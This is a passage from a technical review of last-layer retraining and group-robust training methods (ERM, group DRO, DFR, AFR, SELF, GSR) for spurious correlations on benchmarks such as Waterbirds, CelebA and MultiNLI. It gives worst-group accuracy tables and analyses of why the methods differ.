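The choice of network mattered more than the choice of training method. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 combinations of architecture and pretraining with ERM on Waterbirds and on CelebA, and 40 on each of the other two image datasets. On every dataset except the chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer rose almost linearly with the network's ordinary average accuracy, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

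Worst-group accuracy before refitting followed average accuracy less closely. On CelebA, the best worst-group accuracy without refitting was 51%, from a ResNet-101 with an average accuracy of 95.45%. ConvNeXt XLarge, a large convolutional network, had a higher average accuracy (96.2%) but a lower worst-group accuracy. Some networks evidently score well on the worst group because their last layer happens to suit it, not because their features are better.

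The strongest results came from ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k and then on standard ImageNet. After ERM and refitting, it reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. A better network can thus add 6 points to refitted accuracy on Waterbirds, where group DRO's training added nothing. Even with its original last layer, ConvNeXt scored 88.9% on Waterbirds, close to what group DRO achieves with a ResNet-50. These results are not evidence that ERM beats group DRO, because Izmailov and colleagues did not train ConvNeXt with group DRO and because DFR fits its last layer to the validation set.

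Among ResNet-50 networks, supervised pretraining on ImageNet gave the best features overall. Self-supervised methods were close behind, while random initial weights did far worse on Waterbirds and FMOW. Yang and colleagues later found that worst-group accuracy on image datasets rose consistently as the pretraining data grew from standard ImageNet to ImageNet-21K and then to the even larger SWAG.

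To find out how much of this comes from pretraining alone, Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer of networks that had never seen the training set of the benchmark:

| Dataset | Pretrained network | Refitted without training on the dataset | Refitted after ERM on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large (ImageNet-22k only) | 94.0% | 94.3% |
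| MultiNLI | BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% |

A ResNet-50 that was never trained on Waterbirds thus comes within about three points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy. Networks already learn to recognise birds from ImageNet, and ImageNet-22k includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Training on Waterbirds adds less than five points to the ResNet-50's accuracy after refitting and almost nothing to ConvNeXt's, which leaves little room for one training method to produce better features than another. Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. CelebA is a somewhat better test, but ConvNeXt XLarge reached 88.3% on it without being trained on it.

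On MultiNLI, by contrast, nearly all the useful features come from training on the dataset. An untrained BERT-Base is barely better than chance among three classes, and fine-tuning adds 36 points. If group DRO learned much better features than ERM, the difference should appear here, but it was only 0.7 points. FMOW also requires new features, but group DRO led by only 1.7 points there, so there was little gain to explain.

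However, the group DRO network in this experiment was weak. It scored 73.5% on MultiNLI, compared with about 78% in the studies by Sagawa and colleagues and by Idrissi and colleagues. A stronger group DRO network might have better features, but these are unlikely to explain the 78%. Nguyen and colleagues also reached 78.0% on MultiNLI by training only the last layer with group DRO, on features from ERM. ERM features are therefore good enough for group DRO to match its best results on this dataset, even though DFR scores lower with them.

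### What linear decodability measures

In these experiments, feature quality means only how accurately a linear classifier can predict the label from the features when it is trained on balanced data to rely on the core feature. Features that score well can still represent the spurious attribute just as clearly. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to predict the background from ERM features on Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%.

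DFR is also an imperfect measure of decodability. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the best linear classifier, and on CivilComments it clearly didn't, since refitting lowered early-stopped group DRO from 80.4% to 77.3%. The discarded last layer was itself a linear classifier on the same features, so those features support at least 80.4%. Using the better of group DRO's two last layers on each dataset raises its average lead over refitted ERM from 0.1 to 0.9 points, which is still a small part of the original 19.1-point lead.

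The scale of the features can affect the result as well. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse linear classifiers with an L2 penalty. Suppose the features vary in uncorrelated directions with variances $\lambda_j$, and let $v_j$ be the weight on direction $j$ after rescaling it to a variance of one. The penalty on the original weights is then

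$$\tau \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. If the background direction has four times the variance of the bird direction, using the background costs a quarter as much as using the bird to the same extent. The classifier therefore prefers the background, although both are equally decodable.

Whitening the features eliminates this preference by giving all directions the same variance and removing the correlations between them. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening made linear classifiers more robust and could also improve DFR. DFR already standardises each feature, but this doesn't remove the correlations. Balanced data reduce the problem in DFR, but with unbalanced data, the relative scale of the features could determine which of them the last layer uses.

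### Later comparisons of features

Yang and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test of the same idea on 12 datasets. They trained the feature extractor in the ordinary way or with balancing, did the same for the classifier, and combined the two. Where group labels were unavailable, they balanced classes. The changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, averaged over datasets with the same main problem, were:

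| Main problem in the dataset | Balancing the feature extractor | Balancing the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute values missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations, this agrees with Izmailov and colleagues. Yang and colleagues class MultiNLI as attribute imbalance, where only balancing the feature extractor helped. They conclude that ERM features are not sufficient for every kind of shift. The gain of 1.1 points is small, but it suggests that the result for spurious correlations doesn't extend to every dataset with a rare group.

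*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (2023) compared the features of group DRO and ERM on photographs of skin lesions, without refitting anything. The two methods' features formed similar clusters, although group DRO gave much more weight to the underrepresented group. This supports the same conclusion with a different measure.

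The closest later experiment to the 2022 comparison seems at first to contradict it. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM, group resampling or group DRO, then gave each network a new last layer. Unlike Izmailov and colleagues, they fitted this layer with ERM on the unbalanced training data. The worst-group accuracies were:

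| Training of the features | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6% | 39.6% |
| Group resampling | 46.6% | 36.4% |
| Group DRO | 73.8% | 47.0% |

With the same kind of ordinary last layer, group DRO's features were 22.2 points better than ERM's on Waterbirds and 7.4 points better on CelebA. Both results can be true, because group DRO may make the core feature more prominent, so that an ordinary last layer relies on it more, without making it easier to decode when balanced data are available. Holstege and colleagues describe one way this could happen.

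But the networks also differed in how they were optimised. ERM and group resampling used the Adam optimiser for 10 epochs on Waterbirds, while group DRO used stochastic gradient descent for 20, with a weight decay of 0.01. The two networks trained with Adam scored within about five points of each other and far below the third, so the optimiser could explain much of the gap. Octadion and colleagues needed only networks with clearly different features, because they were studying the reliability of prediction sets, which are sets of labels meant to contain the true one at a stated rate. Refitting the last layers of the same networks on balanced data would show whether the core feature is also more decodable after group DRO, but they kept the ordinary last layer in this experiment.

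It may still be possible to improve the features. *Elastic Representation* (2025) adds a penalty on the representation during training, which raised the worst-group accuracy of ERM by 6.6 points on average and also improved group DRO. But the evaluation covers complete networks, so part of the gain may come from a better last layer. Minority examples also help form good features. When Qiao and colleagues removed the minority groups from the data used to train the feature extractor, accuracy fell even after they refitted the last layer with minority examples.

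### Frozen large models

Freezing the feature extractor makes the question simpler, because any advantage of group DRO must then come from what it trains on top. Zhu, Cui and colleagues, in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, compared methods on frozen versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for its ResNet-50 version and for ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer:

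| Method | Group labels in training | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 7.9 | 11.9 | 65.9 | 28.3 |
| DFR | yes | 73.2 | 80.0 | 89.7 | 85.6 |
| Group DRO | yes | 75.1 | 84.1 | 90.8 | 88.3 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | no | 84.3 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 90.4 |

Without changing the ResNet-50's features, group DRO gained 67.2 points over ERM on Waterbirds and 72.2 on CelebA. Large gains from group DRO therefore don't require better features.

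Project-Probe-Aggregate is a way of training the last layer when the training data have no group labels. It works in three steps:

1. Use CLIP's text encoder to turn the class names into vectors, and remove the directions of these vectors from the image features. Train a linear classifier on what remains. With much of the class information gone, it relies more on the spurious attribute, and the examples it misclassifies mostly belong to minority groups.
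2. Treat the correctly and incorrectly classified examples of each class as separate groups, and train a second linear classifier to predict the group from the full features. During training, add $\tau \log \pi_g$ to the score of each group, where $\pi_g$ is the group's share of the data and $\tau$ is close to 1.
3. Add up the weights of the groups in each class, which gives an ordinary linear classifier for the classes.

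The added term raises the scores of common groups during training, so the classifier has to learn higher scores for rare groups to fit them. The term is removed at test time, but the classifier keeps the higher scores it learned for rare groups. With the true groups of Waterbirds and $\tau = 1$, the term would be $\log(3{,}498/56) \approx 4.1$ higher for landbirds on land than for waterbirds on land.

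Zhu and colleagues describe the resulting classifier as optimal for the average error over groups. However, the optimal rule adds the exponentials of the corrected group scores within each class, so adding the scores themselves approximates it.

The correction for group size contributed most to Project-Probe-Aggregate's results. Without it, the ResNet-50 version fell from 84.3% to 54.4% on Waterbirds and from 91.1% to 29.4% on CelebA. Without the removal of class directions, it fell by 2.7 and 21.1 points. With true group labels instead of inferred ones, the method reached 86.8% and 91.5%, 11.7 and 7.4 points above group DRO on the same frozen features. Group DRO's last layer was therefore not close to optimal here, unlike in the best fine-tuned networks of Izmailov and colleagues. Project-Probe-Aggregate still needed group labels in the validation set to choose its final model on these datasets.

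Octadion and colleagues also trained last layers on four frozen networks. On Waterbirds, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy with all four, including 94.9% with DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer. On CelebA, group DRO on the last layer had the highest worst-group accuracy with three of the four, including 90.5% with CLIP.

The amount of minority data could explain the difference. DFR used held-out data with 202 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training data that group DRO used. For blond men, the counts were 81 for DFR and 1,387 for group DRO. In each case, the better method had more examples of the smallest group.

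An ordinary last layer can still do badly on the worst group after strong pretraining. With DINOv2 features, an ERM last layer reached about 84% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds but only 20.3% on CelebA, where group DRO on the last layer reached 84.6%. Larger models don't reliably solve the problem either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluated 194 vision-language models and found that the size and curation of the training data predicted robustness to spurious correlations more reliably than model size did.

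## Retraining the last layer on unbalanced held-out data

DFR needs group labels for its held-out set so that it can use the same number of examples from every group. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues found that retraining the last layer could raise worst-group accuracy substantially even when minority groups were as rare in the held-out set as in the training set. They called this a "free lunch" because it took no extra data or labels, and they left the explanation to later work. The result raised the possibility that last-layer retraining has a benefit separate from balancing.

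### The free-lunch experiment

LaBonte and colleagues compared two ways of using the same data. One was to train the whole network on all of it with class resampling. The other was to train the network on a random 95% and then retrain its last layer on the remaining 5%, with class resampling in both stages. They used fixed settings and no early stopping, so neither method needed group labels even for tuning. They also repeated the comparison with half of the validation set added to the training data. The worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations over three runs, were:

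| Data | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | whole network only | 72.6 (3.2) | 66.3 (3.2) | 60.2 (2.7) | 67.4 (2.4) |
| | last layer retrained on 5% | 72.4 (3.5) | 74.1 (2.1) | 80.7 (1.1) | 64.4 (1.1) |
| Training set and half of validation set | whole network only | 81.9 (3.4) | 67.2 (5.6) | 61.4 (0.7) | 69.2 (1.6) |
| | last layer retrained on 5% | 83.1 (2.7) | 71.3 (3.2) | 80.8 (0.2) | 65.6 (2.4) |

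Retraining the last layer using only the training set gained 20.5 points on CivilComments and 7.8 on CelebA, made no difference on Waterbirds, and lost 3.0 on MultiNLI. A random 5% of the Waterbirds training set contains only about three waterbirds on land, so the new last layer had few examples of that group to learn from.

LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the MultiNLI network did worse because it had less training data. That seems unlikely to be the whole reason, because adding half of the validation set, which enlarged the training data by 20%, raised the network's accuracy by only 1.8 points.

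To improve worst-group accuracy, the retraining data had to be new to the network. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on the training set itself, worst-group accuracy was 66.9% on CelebA and 61.9% on CivilComments, about the same as without retraining.

Class balancing was also essential. In a second experiment, they used half of the validation set for retraining and varied only how they balanced it:

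| Retraining data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0 (0.8) | 41.9 (1.4) | 57.6 (4.2) | 64.6 (1.0) |
| Class-balanced | 92.6 (0.8) | 73.7 (2.8) | 80.4 (0.8) | 64.7 (1.1) |
| Group-balanced | 92.4 (0.9) | 87.0 (1.1) | 81.8 (1.6) | 70.8 (0.8) |

Balancing the classes closed 94% of the gap between unbalanced and group-balanced retraining on CivilComments and 71% on CelebA. It had no effect on MultiNLI, whose classes are already equal. Training the network itself on balanced classes mattered much less. Class-balanced retraining of an ordinary ERM network's last layer still reached 71.1% on CelebA and 78.4% on CivilComments.

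LaBonte and colleagues also tested how many worst-group examples retraining the last layer requires. They started with a group-balanced set and replaced some of the worst group with an equal number of other examples from the same class. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 images per group and gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. Accuracy fell to 78.2% with 23 blond men and 161 blond women, and to 61.1% with about two blond men, which was still above the 44.1% for ERM. On CivilComments, accuracy stayed between 75.3% and 76.1% as the worst group's share changed.

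In the study's detailed results, a quarter of the worst-group examples gave 56% of the gain from full balance, averaged over the four datasets. The main text gives this figure as 67%, but the detailed results reach 67% only with 37.5% of the examples.

### Choosing examples by disagreement

Class-balanced retraining still fell well short of DFR on CelebA and MultiNLI. To narrow this gap, LaBonte and colleagues proposed selective last-layer fine-tuning (SELF), which looks for useful held-out examples without group labels. Its most successful version has four steps:

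1. Train a network with ERM and keep a copy from early in training.
2. Run both versions on the held-out examples, and measure how much their predicted probabilities differ.
3. Obtain class labels for the examples with the largest differences (20, 100 or 500 of them).
4. Fine-tune the last layer on these examples with class resampling, starting from its existing weights.

A simple model shows why disagreement between two versions of a network could pick out minority examples. Suppose the score adds evidence of size $c$ from the core feature and size $s$ from the spurious attribute, and that one version gives the spurious attribute a weight higher by $\Delta$, and the core feature a weight lower by $\Delta$, than the other version does. On a minority example, the two kinds of evidence point in opposite directions, so the versions' scores differ by $\Delta(c+s)$. The scores differ by $\Delta|c-s|$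 on a majority example, where the evidence points in the same direction. With $c = 2$ and $s = 1$, the disagreement is three times as large on the minority example, whichever version relies more on the spurious attribute.

SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI. It beat class-balanced retraining by 10.2 points on CelebA and 6.0 points on MultiNLI, and was within about three points of group-balanced retraining on every dataset.

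However, better group balance doesn't explain the CelebA result. Blond men made up only 2% of the selected images, compared with 1% of the held-out set and the 25% needed for balance. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples also reached 80.2%, though with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. SELF used group labels to tune the number of examples, the learning rate and the early checkpoint, while class-balanced retraining used fixed settings. Part of SELF's lead may therefore come from tuning.

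Finding many minority examples wasn't enough either. Another version of SELF selected the held-out examples with the highest loss. On CivilComments, 51% of these came from the worst group, yet worst-group accuracy was only 62.7%. After fine-tuning, the network still classified only 0.4% of the selected comments correctly, so the last layer could not fit them with the existing features. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that selecting by loss finds the hardest or noisiest examples, while selecting by disagreement finds uncertain ones.

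### Automatic feature reweighting

Instead of selecting examples, automatic feature reweighting (AFR) keeps the whole held-out set and gives more weight to examples that the ERM network gets wrong. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training set and use the other 20% for the last layer. Each held-out example $i$ gets a weight proportional to

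$$\frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\, e^{-\gamma p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the ERM network assigns to the true class, $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples in that class, and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the reweighting. The weights stay constant during retraining. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

When $\gamma = 4$, an example with $p = 0.1$ has a weight of $e^{-0.4} = 0.67$, and one with $p = 0.95$ has a weight of $e^{-3.8} = 0.022$, so the first counts about 30 times as much. If 5 out of 100 examples from one class have $p = 0.1$ and the other 95 have $p = 0.95$, the 5 hard examples carry about 61% of the total weight.

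If most of the hard examples belong to minority groups, the weights make the groups' shares of the total weight more equal. On Waterbirds with $\gamma = 4.4$, landbirds on land carry 23% of the weight, landbirds on water 15%, and the two groups of waterbirds 31% each. A fifth of the training set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, so these few images carry nearly a third of the weight.

AFR reached worst-group accuracies of 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 68.7% on CivilComments and 73.4% on MultiNLI. It averaged 78.6%, compared with 61.3% for ERM and 82.0% for group DRO in results that Qiu and colleagues cite from earlier papers. AFR thus achieved 84% of group DRO's gain over ERM without using group labels for training, although it used them for tuning. Retraining added an average of 6% to the time for ERM.

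Tuning $\gamma$ matters because its best value depends on the dataset. In short runs without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.3% with $\gamma = 1$, no better than ERM, and 84.4% with $\gamma = 4$. On CelebA, it was 81.1% with $\gamma = 2$ but 61.0% with $\gamma = 8$. A few group labels may be enough to choose a value. On Waterbirds, AFR came close to its best accuracy with five labelled validation examples, while DFR, which had to fit its last layer to those five examples, did worse than ERM.

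CelebA also shows the limits of inferring groups from errors. The ERM network does badly on blond men and fairly badly on blond women, who are about 16 times as numerous. A small $\gamma$ gives blond men too little weight, and a large $\gamma$ gives blond women so much weight that accuracy on non-blond people falls. With true group-balanced weights, the same last layer could reach 86%.

To see whether a better weighting formula would help, Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to balance the groups as well as possible using the ERM predictions and class labels. It couldn't balance them fully either, and the weights it learned fell roughly exponentially with $p$, as AFR's do. The lack of gender information therefore seems to limit AFR more than its formula does.

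### Neural collapse and margin maximisation

Hill and colleagues set out to explain the free lunch in 2025. They first suspected a combination of two known effects.

The first effect is neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class average late in training. Majority groups dominate this average, so collapse could bias the last layer towards them. Held-out examples do not collapse in the same way, because the network hasn't trained on them. The second effect is that unregularised logistic regression tends to approach the maximum-margin classifier, which can be robust under some conditions. Retraining on uncollapsed features might then lead to a better boundary, even if the held-out data is no better balanced than the training data.

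To measure collapse, let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance of the features around their class averages, $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class averages around their own mean, and $K$ the number of classes. Then

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix has none. With a single feature and class averages at −1 and 1, $\Sigma_B$ is 1, so a within-class variance of 0.25 gives $\mathcal{NC}_1 = 0.125$. Complete collapse gives zero.

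Hill and colleagues tracked $\mathcal{NC}_1$ on all four benchmarks and found no strong evidence of neural collapse within the usual training time. The metric did not approach zero even after more than three times as many steps, and its values on training and held-out data stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

The measurement may have missed some collapse, though. For ResNet-50, it covered 100,352 features, 49 times the 2,048 that the last layer takes as input. That matches the size of the network's output before it averages over 49 image positions. Before averaging, birds in different parts of the image produce different features, so the averaged features could be closer to collapse than the measured ones.

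If margin maximisation produced the gains, groups with larger margins should have higher test accuracy. Hill and colleagues found evidence against this. They measured each group's margin as the smallest distance from the boundary among its correctly classified held-out examples. The correlations between margin and test accuracy were only 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds and 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, and close to zero on CivilComments.

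The retrained layer was also still clearly different from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. Such slow progress is expected in theory, because the worst-case error in direction after $t$ steps shrinks like $\log\log t / \log t$. This rate falls by only about a third between a thousand steps and a million.

### Varying the group ratio

Hill and colleagues then tested the effect of balance directly by setting the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the training set and the held-out set. They kept the classes equal in size and the total amount of data in each stage constant. To make the comparison fair, they also included the held-out data when training the ERM networks whose last layer was not retrained.

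Retraining significantly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set had a higher ratio than the training set, and it reduced that accuracy when the ratio was lower. The retrained network performed similarly to an ERM network trained with the held-out set's ratio, especially on CivilComments. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern with Swin-Tiny on the two image datasets.

They also report correlations between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and last-layer retraining, which averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. One of the five CelebA values was only 0.35.

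The correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison of ratios. Each correlation is for a single held-out ratio, so it appears to compare the methods across only five training ratios. A high correlation means that both accuracies rise together as the training set becomes more balanced, which would also happen if better balance improved the features.

Fixing the amount of data also makes the sets small. With 56 waterbirds on land, a fully balanced Waterbirds set can have at most 224 images across both stages. If a fifth of these are used to retrain the last layer, a ratio of 0.05 leaves about one minority image per class, so the results at the lowest ratios are probably noisy.

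On the original benchmarks also, when neither stage balanced the classes, retraining on data with the same group mix either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's. This agrees with the results LaBonte and colleagues got without balancing on CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI.

### The earlier results reconsidered

Hill and colleagues argue that the two earlier methods work by balancing groups indirectly. AFR balances them through its weights, and with $\gamma = 0$ it reduces to class-balanced retraining with loss weighting. Class balancing gives more influence to minority groups in the rarer class. Class-balanced retraining reaches high accuracy on Waterbirds because the validation set has equal numbers of each bird on land and water. When LaBonte and colleagues used only training data, this gain disappeared.

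The free-lunch gains on CelebA and CivilComments need a different explanation, because both stages used class resampling and had the same group mix. Hill and colleagues point out that long training with class resampling makes worst-group accuracy collapse on these same datasets, so retraining started from an unusually poor network. Retraining brought accuracy on both datasets close to that of early-stopped class resampling, so it mostly recovered accuracy that overtraining had lost.

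That recovery is still useful because it lets a practitioner correct a poor choice of balancing method without retraining the whole network. When Hill and colleagues combined different class-balancing methods in the two stages, class-balanced retraining could match the best class-balanced ERM network even if it started from a much worse one. Three combinations, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suggest this gain may depend on the particular examples in the held-out set.

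Besides group balance, retraining needs data the network has not already seen. Retraining on data it had seen gained nothing, even with the same group mix, which fits the earlier evidence that memorised examples are of little use for refitting.

### When equal groups are not the best mix

Hill and colleagues found one exception to the benefit of balance, on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1.0. They explain this with a result by Qiao and colleagues, whose method, group-robust sample reweighting (GSR), learns a weight for each example instead of deriving it from group sizes.

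GSR trains a network with ERM on 90% of the training set and learns weights for the remaining 10%, which needs no group labels. It splits the group-labelled validation set into a target set, which guides the weights, and another half for model selection. In each round, it fits the last layer to the weighted data, measures the loss of each target group, and estimates how a small increase in each example's weight would change these losses. For an example with loss $\ell_i$ and a target loss $L$, the estimate is

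$$\frac{dL}{dw_i} = -\nabla L^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. GSR then raises the weights of helpful examples and lowers those of harmful ones, paying most attention to the groups with the highest losses.

In the earlier one-parameter example, with $L_1 = \theta^2$ and $L_2 = 4(\theta-1)^2$, equal weights of one half give $\theta = 0.8$, where the first group has the higher loss. The slopes of the two losses are 1.6 and −1.6, and $H$ is 5. Increasing the first group's weight changes the first group's loss at a rate of $-1.6 \times 1.6 / 5 = -0.51$, while increasing the second group's weight changes that same loss at a rate of +0.51. The method therefore shifts weight to the first group, towards the group DRO solution.

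The learned weights generally favoured minority groups, but they did not give all groups equal totals on any of the benchmarks. They also varied widely within groups. The resulting worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 92.9 (0.2) | 88.3 (1.1) | 70.1 (0.8) | 74.7 (0.7) | 81.5 |
| GSR | 92.9 (0.0) | 87.0 (0.4) | 71.7 (0.6) | 78.5 (0.3) | 82.5 |
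| Group DRO | 91.4 (1.1) | 88.9 (2.3) | 70.0 (2.0) | 77.7 (1.4) | 82.0 |

Unequal weights clearly helped only on MultiNLI. DFR, which gives every group equal influence, tied with GSR on Waterbirds and did slightly better on CelebA. Equal influence is therefore a good choice on the image benchmarks, though not necessarily the best one.

The MultiNLI score also supports the earlier argument that group DRO's lead there doesn't require changing the weights during training. GSR's final last layer uses ERM features and minimises a loss with constant weights, yet it matches group DRO. But GSR chooses a weight for each example, so its result doesn't show that constant group weights would be enough.

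### Errors in the labels

Balancing groups also depends on correct group labels. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analyse what happens when the recorded spurious attribute is wrong with probability $p$. They assume two equal classes, each with one minority and one majority group. If each minority group has a true share $\pi_0$ of the data, its recorded share is

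$$\tilde{\pi}_0 = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0\right).$$

The second term comes from majority examples with the wrong label. For a correlation of 95%, $\pi_0$ is 2.5%. With an error rate of 5%, the recorded minority consists of true minority examples, which make up 2.375% of the whole dataset, and mislabeled majority examples, which make up another 2.375%, so half of it is wrong. Group subsampling on these labels gives each minority group a true share of about 12.6% instead of the intended 25%. An error rate of 10% reduces the share to 8.2%.

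With unlimited data, group subsampling and group weighting are equivalent. For a simplified model of this case, Stromberg and colleagues prove that the worst-group accuracy of both methods declines to ERM's level as the error rate approaches 50%. In their experiments with error rates up to 20%, both methods declined markedly on CelebA and lost most of their advantage on MultiNLI at rates of 5% to 10%. They were almost unaffected on Waterbirds because the retraining data came from its validation set, where both backgrounds are equally common for each class, so random errors leave the true groups balanced.

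Methods that infer minority examples avoid this problem. Stromberg and colleagues fit a linear classifier with a strong L1 penalty to the unbalanced held-out data, so that it relies mainly on the spurious attribute. They treat the examples it misclassifies as minority examples and give them more weight when retraining the last layer. This method reached 83.5% on CelebA, and when at least 10% of the group labels were wrong, it beat both methods that used those labels. Tuning it still required correct group labels.

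Wrong class labels are a greater danger for such methods, because a mislabelled example also looks like one the network got wrong. In a two-class task, if the ERM network gives an ordinary majority example a probability of 0.95 for its true class, mislabelling it lowers $p$ to 0.05. In AFR with $\gamma = 4$, this multiplies the example's weight by about 37, ignoring the adjustment for class size.

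GSR can detect mislabelled examples because it weights each example by its effect on a clean target set. When Qiao and colleagues changed up to 40% of the class labels in the held-out data, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and GSR gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples weights near zero.

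## Independent tests and failures of last-layer retraining

Most of the favourable results for last-layer retraining come from pretrained networks and held-out sets with a hundred or more examples of every group. Other teams have tested it without these advantages, or examined more than worst-group accuracy, and found several ways it can fall short.

### Very few minority examples

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared DFR with group DRO and three newer methods on small image datasets with very strong spurious correlations:

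- Squares: artificial images in which the brightness of a small red square determines the class and the brightness of the background is spurious
- CelebA Smiling: portraits with an added watermark, whose opacity is spurious
- CelebA Blond: the usual hair-colour task, with gender as the spurious attribute
- Camelyon17: tissue samples with or without breast cancer, in which the colour cast depends on the hospital
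- Follicles: ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, which differ in their cell layers but which a network can often tell apart by size.

The first four datasets each have 800 training and 200 validation images and come in two versions. In the symmetric version, the spurious attribute matches the label in 98% of the images in each class. This leaves two minority groups, each with 8 training images and 2 validation images. The asymmetric version has only one minority group of that size. Follicles keeps its natural proportions, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

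For each dataset, Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from random weights with ERM, then tried to correct it with each method. Group DRO continued to train the whole network on all the training data. DFR retrained the last layer on a balanced subset of the same data, usually 32 images but 372 for Follicles.

Two of the newer methods start by finding the direction $v$ in which the network's features vary with the spurious attribute. P-ClArC then moves all images to the same position along this direction. If $v$ has length one and $z$ is the average of the features without the attribute, it replaces the features $a$ with

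$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z).$$

RR-ClArC leaves the features in place and instead continues training with a penalty on how strongly the output responds to changes along $v$. The third method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new training images:

1. A generative model alters each image until the classifier changes its prediction.
2. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the image now really belongs to the other class.
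3. If it doesn't, for example because only the watermark has changed, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The last layer trains on the enlarged dataset.

The worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | Before correction | Group DRO | DFR | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 50.3 | 4.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 |
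| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 4.8 | 34.1 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 42.7 | 1.5 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 39.4 | 35.8 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 43.0 | 41.8 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 53.9 | 23.0 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 |
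| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 75.6 | 60.5 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Average | 22.3 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 |

Group DRO beat DFR on seven of the nine datasets and by 12.6 points on average. Its lead was much smaller in mean accuracy over the four groups, the measure Delzer and Bender used to choose their models. Group DRO was ahead on five datasets by that measure and averaged 71.3%, compared with 68.8% for DFR. RR-ClArC and CFKD had higher averages than both methods on both measures, though CFKD failed on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data.

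Individual scores are unreliable because two validation images are too few to measure how well a model handles a group. On the symmetric CelebA Smiling data, group DRO reached only 4.8% with the true group labels but 40.8% with labels inferred by clustering explanations of the network's predictions. The inferred labels can't have been more informative than the true ones, since only 20% of the images assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. Delzer and Bender don't report how much scores varied between runs.

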